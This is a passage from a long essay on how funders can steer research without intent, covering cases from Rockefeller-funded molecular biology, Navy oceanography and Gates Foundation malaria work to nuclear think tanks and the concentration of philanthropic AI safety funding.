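Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they can't prove intent, because no lawsuits have forced the release of internal documents, and that the harm done by a recommendation algorithm is much harder to show than the harm done by a cigarette. They say they kept the tobacco analogy because colleagues who read early versions could not see how funding might sway research, and became more critical once the analogy had given them a bad feeling about the funding.

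I think the tobacco comparison is less useful than it could have been. Abdalla and Abdalla's main claim is that money can distort a field without anyone intending it, and they regard most academics as honest and skilled. Tobacco is a poor precedent for that claim because the companies intended nearly everything they did. People resent the companies for lying, but Abdalla and Abdalla say their argument doesn't depend on lies. A better precedent would be a funder that was open about its aims and believed it was doing good, which is roughly what biologists had in the 1930s.

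### The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

Warren Weaver, a mathematician who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division from 1932, thought biology was ready for the methods of physics and chemistry. The Rockefeller Archive Center reports that he wondered why people seemed to know so much less about human beings than about atoms, and that he coined the term "molecular biology" in 1938. *A Report on Scientific Branch Creation* says that from 1933 his division funded what it called quantitative biology at the expense of every other area of science. Many scientists who moved into the field from physics or biochemistry in the mid-1940s still thought they were risking their careers.

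*Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* describes Weaver funding physicists, chemists and mathematicians who were willing to apply their instruments and techniques to biological questions. Kohler (1976), in *The management of science*, credits him with much of the support for bringing isotopes, ultracentrifuges (which separate molecules by spinning them very fast) and X-ray crystallography (which works out a molecule's structure from how it scatters X-rays) into biology.

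Historians agree on most of this. They disagree about whether Weaver's money changed what biology became.

#### Kay and the shared outlook

In *The Molecular Vision of Life*, the historian Lily Kay argued that the Foundation, whose leaders had wide social ambitions, shaped the field's content. CounterPunch's *The Meaning of Life* (2017) reproduces a passage from Kay's book in which Max Mason, who took charge of the Foundation in 1929, describes its work as directed to human behaviour, "with the aim of control through understanding". Kay thought that a biology of molecules suited these patrons because it promised that people could intervene in life and redesign it, and they hoped to do something similar for society.

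Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who had taught at Caltech, read Kay's book as a conspiracy theory when he reviewed it for the university's magazine. Kay (1993) replied that he had drawn exactly the conclusions her introduction warned against. The Foundation's officers and trustees wrote openly about its interest in social control, and it had not manipulated the scientists. Caltech's leading researchers, such as the chemist Linus Pauling, advised the Foundation and often told its officers how to plan, so they "used" it as much as it used them. Kay called the result a coproduction by patrons and researchers, who were "cut of the same cultural cloth".

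Kay's account is therefore quite close to structural capture, with sincere people on both sides. If the officers and the scientists already saw the world the same way, neither had to persuade the other, and one would expect an archive full of friendly letters. But one would expect the same letters if the scientists were simply right about where biology should go and the officers were sensible enough to listen.

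Sinsheimer took the second view in his reply, which Engineering & Science printed later that year. He wrote that scientists do not think in terms of social control, and that their field developed as it did because of the structure of nature and the arrival of new tools, such as X-ray diffraction, electron microscopes and ultracentrifuges. He thought the middle of the century was the natural time for molecular biology.

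He was surely right about his and his colleagues' motives, but a scientist's motives don't explain why she had a laboratory and somebody with different interests didn't. His argument about tools also supports Kay more than he seems to have noticed. The Foundation was paying to bring those tools into biology, and if the tools determined what biologists could study, whoever chose them had some influence over the research.

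#### Kohler and the management of science

The other main account is by the historian Robert Kohler. The publisher of his *Partners in Science* describes ambitious academics and foundation officers as "intimate" partners who worked out the modern system of grants together. In Kohler's account, Weaver was mostly a manager who got to know scientists personally, gave them grants for particular projects and built networks across disciplines. He cared less about solving any given problem than about helping people who worked in the style he liked.

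Kohler admires Weaver, but doesn't claim that Weaver's programme led directly to the genetics that followed the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology*, a celebratory account by an association of donors, is less careful and credits the Foundation with establishing the new science "almost singlehandedly". Kay's critics on the side of the scientists would object less to this claim than to her politics, though it attributes at least as much power to the Foundation as she did.

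Kay and Kohler differ on how much the patron's view of society entered the science, but they can both be right about the grants. Still, funding a style of work is not neutral. If Weaver preferred biologists who worked like physicists, he was selecting by method, which is all the simulated company does in Holman and Bruner's model.

#### Abir-Am's objection

In 1982 the historian Pnina Abir-Am attacked the assumption that the Rockefeller Foundation had been central to molecular biology, arguing that its contribution was more apparent than real. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister, 2011) sets out her argument. Weaver chose scientists with a talent for administration and funded them to apply the techniques of physics to living things, a policy Abir-Am called a "colonisation" of biology. The Foundation was one of the steadiest sources of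 money for the subject between 1930 and 1960, but it doesn't follow that it was responsible for the discipline that emerged in the 1960s. By then the war had made governments the main patrons.

She also thought the policy had costs. In the 1930s a Cambridge group around the biochemist Joseph Needham wanted an institute to study how organisms take their shape, using physics and chemistry, and the Foundation declined to build it. CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations* notes that historians still argue about whether Weaver's policies concentrated power unfairly and failed to sustain promising lines of research. A study of agenda steering needs evidence like the Cambridge case, where the rejected proposal survives in the files, although it doesn't show what the institute would have discovered.

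Four scholars replied in *Social Studies of Science* in 1984. Edward Yoxen doubted that technology transfer had been so important. He thought the Foundation chose problems, experimental systems and methods partly to change what counted as an explanation in biology. John Fuerst argued that physics had supplied some of the field's questions as well as its techniques. Robert Olby discussed Weaver's support for Pauling and for William Astbury, who studied the structure of fibres with X-rays, while Ditta Bartels asked whether the policy had succeeded or failed. Abir-Am answered that Yoxen and Fuerst had mistaken the Foundation's philosophy for what it did with its money. That philosophy, which she called a slightly old-fashioned positivism, was that physics should explain life. The Foundation's money paid for equipment and people who could use it.

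The disagreement matters because Yoxen's version is a more serious form of capture than Abir-Am's. A funder who buys centrifuges for biologists changes what they can measure, while one who changes what counts as an explanation affects which answers they will accept, possibly long after the grants end.

#### A discovery nobody had planned

García Deister tests these claims on the operon, a group of genes that a cell switches on and off together. François Jacob and Jacques Monod described it in 1961 and won a Nobel Prize four years later. In the 1950s, Jacob worked in the attic of the Pasteur Institute in Paris, studying viruses that lie dormant inside bacteria, while Monod worked on the ground floor, studying how bacteria start making the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Gene regulation became a problem that anyone could set out to solve only after they saw that their two sets of results could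 be the same phenomenon, even though their discovery looks in hindsight like a solution to one of the great problems that the Foundation wanted solved.

In 1945 Pauling sent the Foundation a plan for fifteen years of research on the "central problems of biology", at a cost of six million dollars. His list included proteins but not gene regulation. Proteins became central to the Foundation's programme, although Oswald Avery and two colleagues had reported evidence in 1944 that genes are made of DNA. In this case the scientist was steering the funder, and both sincerely believed in the importance of proteins.

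García Deister concludes that the Foundation organised its investments around moving techniques between disciplines rather than around problems chosen in advance. This is reassuring, since it suggests that a patron can set a field's style without determining its discoveries. However, it is a single case, from a laboratory partly outside the American system. The Foundation also supplied equipment in the mid-1950s, when Monod became head of his department, so we cannot tell from the operon what biologists would have found without the Foundation.

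### Foundations and social science

The Rockefeller charities also paid for much of the growth of social science between the wars, and sociologists had a similar argument about that. Donald Fisher argued in the journal *Sociology* in 1983 that the foundations had helped produce and maintain hegemony, the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's term for the rule of a class whose outlook everyone else accepts as common sense. He claimed that the foundations favoured practical, empirical research that could help manage capitalist society, and did little for work that questioned it.

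Martin Bulmer replied the following year that Fisher had overstated the foundations' power and understated the scholars'. He argued that foundation officers relied on academics for advice and often wanted better knowledge for its own sake, and that social scientists had their own reasons for wanting to count things and do fieldwork. Fisher answered him in the same issue.

Fisher and Bulmer could both point to the same grants. It is hard to say what would count against Fisher's position, because leaving scholars entirely free would also be good for a foundation's reputation. The problem for Bulmer is that scholars would also feel free if the foundations had chosen people who already agreed with them, so the scholars' independence is weak evidence that the money made no difference.

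### What the Navy needed to know

The US Navy was in some ways the most sincere of the three funders. It had no favourite theory of the ocean, and it would have been in danger if its oceanographers had told it what it wanted to hear.

Sound travels a long way under water, while light and radio waves soon fade, so submarines and the people hunting them rely on listening. Sound also bends when the temperature, saltiness or pressure of the water changes, so a submarine can hide beneath a layer where the temperature drops sharply. During the Cold War the Navy therefore generously funded research on ocean temperature, currents and the shape of the sea floor.

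In *Science on a Mission* (2021), the historian Naomi Oreskes uses archives to examine how Navy funding shaped what oceanographers did and didn't learn. They learned a great deal about how sound and submarines travel through the sea, and much less about what lives in it. Many felt that they were pursuing their own questions and letting the Navy pay, but some did not. In the early 1960s, several senior scientists at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts rebelled against its director, Paul Fye, whom they thought too willing to organise the institution around the Navy's needs.

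Oreskes's whale example is the most convincing. In the 1990s a group of oceanographers studying climate change planned to measure the warming of the oceans by sending sound across them, since sound travels faster in warmer water. The plan used what they had learned from the Navy. Members of the public objected that the noise might harm whales, and the scientists could not reassure them because, although they were experts on sound in the sea, hardly anybody had studied its effects on marine animals.

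The discovery of life around deep-sea hot springs is a more famous case, but a less clear one. In 1977 scientists looked for hot springs on the Pacific floor near the Galápagos Islands, using *Alvin*, a small research submarine that the Navy had paid for. Around the springs they found giant worms and clams living on energy from chemicals instead of sunlight. The expedition had no biologists on board, although this was one of the great biological discoveries of the century. Nobody had known there was anything there for a biologist to study, so their absence was not clearly neglect. But if the field had included more biologists, its researchers might have been more curious.

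The Navy's secrecy harmed research in a way that ordinary donors don't. The Navy classified detailed measurements of sea-floor depth while geologists were arguing about whether the continents move and needed those measurements. Some scientists with access to the data could not show it to colleagues. Outsiders therefore had no way to check what these scientists said about the sea floor, even though no one was lying.

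The Navy may have drawn people away from marine biology, even if it took no money from the field. A student in 1960 who loved the sea and wanted a career could see which subjects had ships and jobs. Some of those who became experts on sound might otherwise have studied whales, though nobody knows how many. A defender of the Navy can fairly reply that without its money there would have been fewer oceanographers of any kind.

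### Was there another physics?

The military also funded physics, on a larger scale. In *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987), the historian Paul Forman argued that military money had redirected American physics after the Second World War towards techniques and devices that the armed forces could use, such as masers, the forerunners of lasers. Physicists believed that they were using the military to pay for basic research, but Forman thought that the military had gained more from the arrangement, and that physicists had lost control of their discipline without noticing.

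Daniel Kevles, another historian of physics, replied to Forman in *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990). He agreed that defence had a large influence on what physicists did, but objected that physics had no true course from which it could have been diverted. Physics is what physicists do, and they have always done it with somebody's money and for somebody's purposes. Physics paid for by industry or universities would have had its own slant.

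Kevles is right that nobody can show what undistorted physics would have looked like, but Forman doesn't need to show this. He could claim only that American physics would have been different under another patron, and that physicists underestimated this. That claim is still counterfactual, but it drops the suggestion that the armed forces corrupted a pure science and keeps most of what a government or a donor would want to know.

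All these historians broadly agree about the money. Kay's critics don't deny that the Rockefeller Foundation paid for molecular biology, and Kevles doesn't deny that the armed forces paid for physics. They disagree about what researchers would have done otherwise, and more archives may not help much, because people seldom record the careers they didn't pursue. Foreign comparisons are not a complete answer either. French biologists valued American foundation money partly because their own institutions were slow to separate biology from medicine, so the most obvious foreign comparison for American molecular biology had some of the same funders.

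## Researchers' own testimony: malaria, nuclear policy and behavioural science

People rarely write down the projects they gave up, but some will talk about them. In malaria research, a senior official complained about a foundation and the scientists it paid. In nuclear policy, analysts told interviewers what they avoid writing about. In behavioural science, two well-known professors accused themselves.

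### Kochi's cartel

In the late 1990s the world spent as little as 84 million dollars a year on malaria research. The Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation then put in about 1.2 billion dollars between 2000 and early 2008. McNeil (2008), in *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized*, reported on a memo that Arata Kochi, the malaria chief of the World Health Organization (WHO), had sent to his boss late in 2007. Kochi called the money crucial but warned of "far-reaching, largely unintended consequences". His reasoning went as follows:

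1. Many of the world's leading malaria scientists belong to a group in which each member's research funding is linked to the others'.
2. Each of them therefore has "a vested interest to safeguard the work of the others".
3. It becomes harder and harder to get an independent review of a research proposal.

Kochi called the group a "cartel", but nobody in it has to be dishonest. A reviewer may sincerely admire a colleague's proposal, but she would also lose something by disliking it.

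Suppose forty people are competent to judge a certain kind of proposal, and a funder draws ten of them into linked projects. A randomly chosen panel of three will include nobody from those projects about 41 per cent of the time. If the funder draws in thirty, the figure falls to about 1 per cent. McNeil's account of the memo doesn't give the number of qualified malaria reviewers or how many were in linked projects, so it doesn't show how close the field had come to running out of independent reviewers.

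Kochi also complained that the Foundation pressed WHO to turn the results of Foundation-funded research into policy. He described the Foundation's decision-making as a closed process, accountable only to itself.

Tadataka Yamada, who ran the Foundation's global health programme, replied that the Foundation did not hold scientists captive and encouraged "a lot of external review". A WHO spokeswoman said the memo was one department's view, and that the committees that set WHO's policies included people without Gates money. Amir Attaran, a health policy expert in Ottawa, thought Kochi was "dead right" and complained of groupthink in Gates-financed policy groups. But he believed scientists feared the Foundation's malaria chief, whom he called autocratic, rather than the Foundation. If so, replacing the malaria chief might have solved the problem, which would make it less structural than Kochi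 thought.

Some grantees answered a similar charge the following year. In *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health*, McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues (2009) analysed 1,094 grants worth 8.95 billion dollars and concluded that the Foundation awarded grants through personal networks, without independent review. Recipients of large malaria awards objected in a letter to the *Lancet*, *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*. They said they knew their project officers well, but that this did not make the review less rigorous.

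They were well placed to know how much paperwork the Foundation had demanded, but less able to judge whether their reviewers had a stake in their success, because applicants who get a grant have little reason to wonder about that.

McCoy and colleagues found that twenty organisations shared 65 per cent of the Foundation's money, and that in 2007 it spent 1.22 billion dollars on global health, compared with WHO's annual budget of about 1.65 billion. WHO was also a major grantee. A more recent study, *Big food and the World Health Organization*, still counts the Foundation among WHO's top funders and describes how it can influence priorities by earmarking its donations.

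The Gates Foundation's goals also affected what scientists worked on. After Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria in 2007, the Foundation put much of its emphasis on a vaccine to stop mosquitoes from passing the disease on, according to KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria*. A vaccinated person could still catch malaria. Such a vaccine makes more sense to someone who expects eradication to succeed.

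### The drug for infants

Kochi's example of pressure on WHO concerned IPTi, a treatment in which babies receive an old malaria drug when they come in for vaccinations. A trial in Tanzania, published in 2001, found that it reduced malaria cases by 59 per cent. In 2003 researchers formed a consortium with Gates money to test it elsewhere. They planned to have enough evidence for a WHO recommendation by the end of 2005.

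In October 2006 the Foundation gave WHO about 2.2 million dollars to have experts assess the consortium's results. The Gates Foundation's public record of the grant, *World Health Organization* (2006), says the purpose was to ensure that these results "result in a WHO policy recommendation". A recommendation can in principle go either way, but an interviewee in D'Souza and Parkhurst's *When "Good Evidence" Is Not Enough* (2018) recalled that the consortium called its decision date the "green line", and took this to mean green for go.

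WHO's experts did recommend the treatment that month. But the later trials showed much less benefit than the first, and early in 2007 researchers reported severe reactions to the drug in two trials in Ghana. WHO cancelled its final review meeting, and in October 2007 its experts declined to recommend general use. The Foundation had meanwhile commissioned a separate review from the US Institute of Medicine, whose conclusions were more favourable. WHO finally recommended the treatment in 2009, for areas with moderate or high transmission.

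According to Oliveira Cruz and Walt (2012), in *Brokering the boundary between science and advocacy*, the German government was the main funder of both Ghanaian trials. The awkward safety results therefore came from studies funded mainly from outside the consortium, as one would hope in a field with several funders. But two trials prove little, and the consortium itself paid for a trial elsewhere in Tanzania that found no protection.

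Oliveira Cruz and Walt interviewed 22 people involved in the dispute internationally. Some worried that colleagues would not disagree openly in front of the Foundation, or that less experienced researchers would be too intimidated to ask questions. One wondered whether there was a "party line" in favour of the treatment. Others found the Foundation's involvement helpful, and many in the consortium thought the biased party was Kochi, WHO's malaria director, who they believed had doubts about the drug and too much influence over the review. Kochi's own testimony therefore comes from a party to the dispute.

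D'Souza and Parkhurst compare IPTi with other research the Foundation funded, on giving malaria drugs to young children during the rainy months in parts of West Africa. The resulting proposal went through WHO smoothly, and people on all sides praised the process. Its trials found 75 per cent protection on average, compared with 30 per cent for IPTi, and its researchers never formed a consortium with a policy goal. WHO had also reformed its committees by then. Evidently, a dominant funder doesn't always produce a fight like the one over IPTi. But WHO had little reason to refuse a proposal with such strong evidence, so this case doesn't test whether it could have.

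### Nuclear analysts and their donors

Some funders of nuclear policy analysis make nuclear weapons or rely on them for defence. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, two researchers at Sciences Po in Paris, examined the donors of 45 of the world's top foreign policy and defence think tanks. They report that all 45 took money from companies that build or maintain nuclear weapon systems (58 per cent) or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence (91 per cent). They also report that 56 per cent took money from both, which implies a total of about 42 think tanks rather than 45, but the discrepancy hardly affects the argument.

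A bigger difficulty is that Egeland and Pelopidas's list of 39 governments includes every member of NATO. A Danish grant therefore counts as money from a nuclear vested interest, even if it pays for work on fisheries. The researchers could not tell which programme a donation had reached. They also left out donors who want disarmament, whose spending they believe is tiny.

Their interviews are more revealing. In 2020 and 2021 they spoke to nine current or former think tank analysts and four people who had managed grants for funders. They sorted what they heard into three mechanisms:

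- Censorship, which was rare. One researcher resigned after a director cancelled a project, citing pressure from its main funder. Another said that a government had bankrupted a think tank by withdrawing its money after critical work on deterrence.
- Self-censorship, which all but one or two of the analysts admitted to. Asked about avoiding topics that donors or managers would dislike, one answered, "all the time".
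- "Perspective filtering", in which donors decide whose views get a platform in the first place.

The funders largely confirmed the second. A former grant manager for a foreign ministry said that its "main deterrent" was the power to refuse future grants. A manager at a defence contractor hoped that recipients would think twice before contradicting the company, and admitted little interest in their research. People seldom volunteer such things about themselves, so these admissions deserve more weight than a complaint from a disappointed analyst.

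However, neither a funder who buys silence nor an analyst who knowingly sells it is sincere in the sense used here, so only filtering is structural capture. Egeland and Pelopidas consider filtering the most important of the three, and write that analysts who support orthodox policies "may well believe everything they say". Yet their interviews are much better evidence for the other two, because an analyst can remember her director cancelling a project but not a donor passing over someone she never met.

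The analysts disagreed about whether several donors are better than one. One analyst thought a variety of donors gave researchers more freedom, while another said that trying to please them all reduced every report to a banal consensus. If the second analyst is right, adding funders may protect a field from one donor's opinions without making it more adventurous.

Egeland and Pelopidas are not neutral either. In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, they note that their own research programme refuses money from nuclear stakeholders. Refusing it makes them freer to write such a paper, but also gives them a reason to think the refusal matters.

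### When MacArthur left

In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation announced that it would end some four decades of funding for work on nuclear risks. It estimated that it was providing about 45 per cent of the philanthropic money for independent groups in the field. According to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, it had spent 100 million dollars on this work between 2015 and 2020, and it followed the announcement with a final programme of 30 million.

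When a funder leaves, its grantees have to look for money elsewhere, which shows how much the field depended on it. John Tierney, who led a Washington arms control centre, wrote to supporters "with considerable urgency" in *'A big blow'* (2021) about losing a funder of more than two decades. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), based on interviews with 68 people, looked at ten organisations that MacArthur considered foundational to the field. Fewer than half had found any funding to replace MacArthur's, and most worried about whether they could carry on as before. Grantees said many organisations owed their existence to MacArthur. A few observed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, partly for lack of money.

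This evidence shows that the field depended on MacArthur, but not that MacArthur had skewed its conclusions. One could look for bias by comparing what the same organisations wrote before and after the money ended, but Russia invaded Ukraine in between, which gave analysts plenty of other reasons to change their minds about nuclear weapons.

One analyst told Egeland and Pelopidas that nobody would fund work that questioned deterrence, but MacArthur's final programme included 4.3 million dollars for five grantees to do exactly that. The sum was small, and it came as MacArthur was leaving the field. Egeland and Pelopidas expected its departure to increase the relative influence of arms companies and governments. A large donor can therefore make a field dependent on it while also limiting the influence of worse donors, and its departure does not free the field if the remaining donors agree with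 one another.

### Two professors change their minds

In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023), Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argue that behavioural scientists, themselves included, had put too much effort into changing individuals (the "i-frame") and too little into changing the systems they live in (the "s-frame"). An i-frame researcher might send people messages about their energy use, while an s-frame researcher might study how to win support for a carbon tax. Chater and Loewenstein do not complain of being silenced; they now believe that their old approach was a mistake and that its results had been "disappointingly modest".

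Chater and Loewenstein also think the mistake suited companies. One of their main examples, described by History News Network, is the carbon footprint calculator that the oil company BP introduced in 2002. It prompted people to think about biking to work, when regulating industrial emissions would have done far more. They had themselves advised on projects to nudge consumers towards smaller footprints. They presumably believed in this work, and BP did not need to persuade them because they were already studying the question the company preferred.

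It is less clear that corporate interests caused the field's preference. Nudges are simple and cheap, and governments like cheap policies that offend nobody. People also naturally explain problems by looking at individuals. The field might have developed the same preference without corporate influence, even if companies benefited from it.

The journal printed the article with many commentaries. In their reply, Chater and Loewenstein wrote that far more of these supported their main idea than they had expected, but that Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who wrote *Nudge*, were among those who thought their worries misplaced or exaggerated. One critic, who had led such work for more than a decade, said it was meant to bring behavioural science into existing policies and was never supposed to replace changes to systems. The critic also said that Chater and Loewenstein had paid too much attention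 to the political slogans used to promote nudges.

That critic was also testifying about what people in the field had intended, and from at least as much experience. Chater and Loewenstein are reliable witnesses to their own change of mind, but they are guessing when they write that they "suspect" many colleagues made the same mistake. The critic had a career's work to defend, while Chater and Loewenstein had less to gain from admitting an error. Still, a public conversion attracts readers, and theirs led to a research programme, which *An s-frame agenda for behavioral public policy research* (Connolly, Loewenstein and Chater, 2024) sets out.

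The philosophers Bright, Parry and Thoma largely accepted Chater and Loewenstein's diagnosis but raised a different objection. In *The Influence of Private Interests on Research in Behavioural Public Policy*, they call private influence over research a system-level problem in its own right. Chater and Loewenstein had urged behavioural scientists to focus on systems, but that is an appeal to individuals. A scientist who follows the advice still has to find funding, and the companies that liked the old questions have no reason to fund the new ones.

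### Who can testify

Interviews can show that something happens, but not how often. Egeland and Pelopidas say that their sample was not representative. They found some of their interviewees by asking others for suggestions, and people tend to suggest those who share their concerns. Nobody can count the analysts who had the same experiences and kept quiet, or those who had nothing to report and so never came forward.

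Testimony from rejected applicants is also hard to assess because some of them had bad proposals, and few people believe their own proposal was bad. The same caution applies to researchers of existential risk and biosecurity, who have made much the same complaints about their main funders. It would still be wrong to dismiss these complaints, because in a captured field rejected applicants would have the most to complain about. Documents can help to check such complaints. For example, the Foundation's record of its grant to WHO supports part of what Kochi wrote, whatever his motives.

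Testimony from contented grantees is no easier to interpret. Grantees who always agreed with their funder will feel free, like the social scientists Bulmer defended. Others may have drifted in their views over ten years and noticed as little as Murrie's forensic experts did.

Researchers in all three fields talked mainly about which questions people pursued and whose views were heard, and seldom about changed results. Their testimony fits agenda steering better than result bias. But the funders had quite different aims. The Gates Foundation wanted fewer children to die of malaria and would have gained nothing from promoting a drug that didn't work, whereas weapons makers and oil companies had products to protect.

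The fields also differed in what happened to people who disagreed. WHO withheld the recommendation the Foundation wanted for nearly two years, although the Foundation was one of its largest donors. Chater and Loewenstein criticised their own field in a leading journal and kept their careers. The nuclear analysts spoke anonymously, and two of them described a project and a think tank that disappeared after upsetting a donor. Some analysts had already left their think tanks because they felt they lacked freedom. Former members of a field can speak more openly than people who still need its money, but they are harder to find, and a survey of current grantees will miss them.

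## AI safety: who pays, and what that appears to change

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to stop advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Outside the AI companies, a few very rich people pay for most of this work, and many of the people involved know one another. The funders publish a good deal about their grants, so readers can work out roughly where the money comes from.

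The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its founders and many of its early staff sympathised with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use reason and evidence to do as much good as possible.

### Counting the money

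Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main philanthropic funders, with best guesses where they publish no totals.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expects to give in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
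| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| Four smaller funders | $7m | $33m |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 per cent of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54 per cent in 2026. Its share is falling even though its spending has more than doubled, because several other funders are growing faster or have just started. But much of the 2026 column is planned spending. In June the OpenAI Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants, but by November it had not published a list.

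Some of the $409 million went to catastrophic risks other than AI. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The figure in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's row is also too high, because only 86 per cent of its 2025 money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Using the narrower figures for both funders lowers Coefficient Giving's 2025 share only to about 70 per cent.

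Other estimates are much lower because they use a different denominator. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article from 2026, puts the share at 30 to 40 per cent of all tracked funding "from any source". But it counts only about $336 million from Coefficient Giving since 2017, less than the organisation gave in 2025 alone.

Another low figure can be derived from Coefficient Giving's own *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which estimates that philanthropists spent about twenty times as much on climate change in 2023 ($9 billion to $15 billion) as on AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, of which $168 million is 22 to 37 per cent. The same article describes Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, so probably either its estimate uses a broad definition of the field or the $168 million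 leaves something out, such as policy work.

None of these totals reliably includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. If companies and governments had spent another $500 million in 2025 (an illustrative figure), Coefficient Giving's share would fall from 72 to 38 per cent. An explanation of why AI researchers in general believe what they do should include that money. But the philanthropic share matters more to a researcher who wants to criticise AI companies, because she can't easily do that while working for them.

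Governments often pay alongside the same donors. The backers of the British government's Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million, include Schmidt Sciences, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic and OpenAI. In the United States, the National Science Foundation has a $10.9 million programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy. Companies have also started to offer outsiders money or equipment. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for research in Britain.

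The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to give away the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Moskovitz joined him in 2026 and is paying $29 million of the $63 million in the fund's main round. He also offered about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons, in which invited evaluators advise a group of donors. The table therefore makes the donors look more varied than they are. It reflects the variety of judgement more accurately, because a dozen part-time recommenders, not Coefficient Giving's staff, choose the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants.

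Totals over longer periods are less reliable. Manifund's Trace database covers $3.5 billion of AI safety funding since 2007, but Manifund warns that AI did most of the sorting by cause and that some funders' totals are guesses.

### Why the largest funder wants company

Coefficient Giving does not defend its dominance. It gives four reasons for wanting other donors:

- Good Ventures declines some grants that Coefficient Giving's staff consider outstanding. Some conservative groups working on AI policy, for example, may not suit it.
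- Policy groups need funders who fit their politics and country. A European group benefits from visibly European money.
- Other donors can correct its "blind spots" and make bets it would not make.
- The field has too little money for the size of the risk.

Coefficient Giving also admits to a blind spot. As AI systems improved, it was slow to see that technical safety research had become more valuable, and by 2025 it was "playing catch-up". The Tactical Opportunities Fund had meanwhile been paying for some of that work, which is a good argument for a second funder. The admission counts in Coefficient Giving's favour, because many organisations would have called the same delay prudence.

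Coefficient Giving says that when other donors ask for advice, it can usually recommend grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures would fund. This claim comes from an appeal to donors, so Coefficient Giving has an incentive to make the opportunities look good. If the claim is true, the field's main funder is passing over work that its own advisers consider more cost-effective than some of what it funds.

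Many of the organisation's top grantees want only a minority of their income to come from one source, so each dollar they raise elsewhere can allow Good Ventures to give about one more. This limit protects grantees from depending on one donor, but a group with no other supporters may find it harder to get money from the largest donor.

### A small world

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) traces how effective altruism, concern about existential risk and AI safety came together. It describes four ways in which the community develops and spreads its ideas: careers advice and web forums, forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises the findings as close-knit networks, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a small group with a large influence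 on policy. It also cites the earlier paper on the risk of a monoculture, in which everybody thinks alike. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the ideas spread, which doesn't show whether they are right.

Funders pay for much of the training and support that brings people into AI safety. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, has received $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving. After a newcomer takes a course, BlueDot can give them a grant to change career, another to start an organisation, and then an introduction to Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving also supports MATS, which pairs young researchers with established ones and reports that 80 per cent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety. In Holman and Bruner's simulation of drug research, newcomers learned their methods from the most productive researchers, but in AI safety the largest funder also pays directly for newcomers'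 training.

The funders also draw on some of the same people. The head of the Tactical Opportunities Fund advises Schmidt Sciences on AI safety. The head of the Transformative AI Fund is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. The director of Schmidt's AI institute left in July 2026 for the OpenAI Foundation. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites a review that found only a few dozen AI safety grantmakers worldwide, many of them junior.

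Grantmakers also know the people they fund. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, has said that many of its employees were "socially integrated into the AI safety community". People who have worked in Berkeley, California, where much of the field has its offices, describe researchers and grantmakers who share workplaces, go to the same parties and sometimes date each other. All three ties in Kwak's account of cultural capture (identity, status and relationships) are present.

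Ties between grantmakers and researchers don't necessarily do harm. A grantmaker who knows an applicant's work can tell a good researcher from a good writer of proposals, and someone with no ties to the field might not understand the research. But applicants whom nobody knows are at a disadvantage. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar point about the field's distance from universities, which freed it from academic baggage but may also have deprived it of some academic strengths.

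### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

Researchers in AI ethics, a neighbouring field concerned with present harms such as biased decisions, may be best placed to challenge AI safety's assumptions. Some think talk of catastrophe takes money and attention from people AI is already hurting. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how often the two groups write papers together.

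The researchers started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. A paper counted as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. They then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one group, either safety or ethics.

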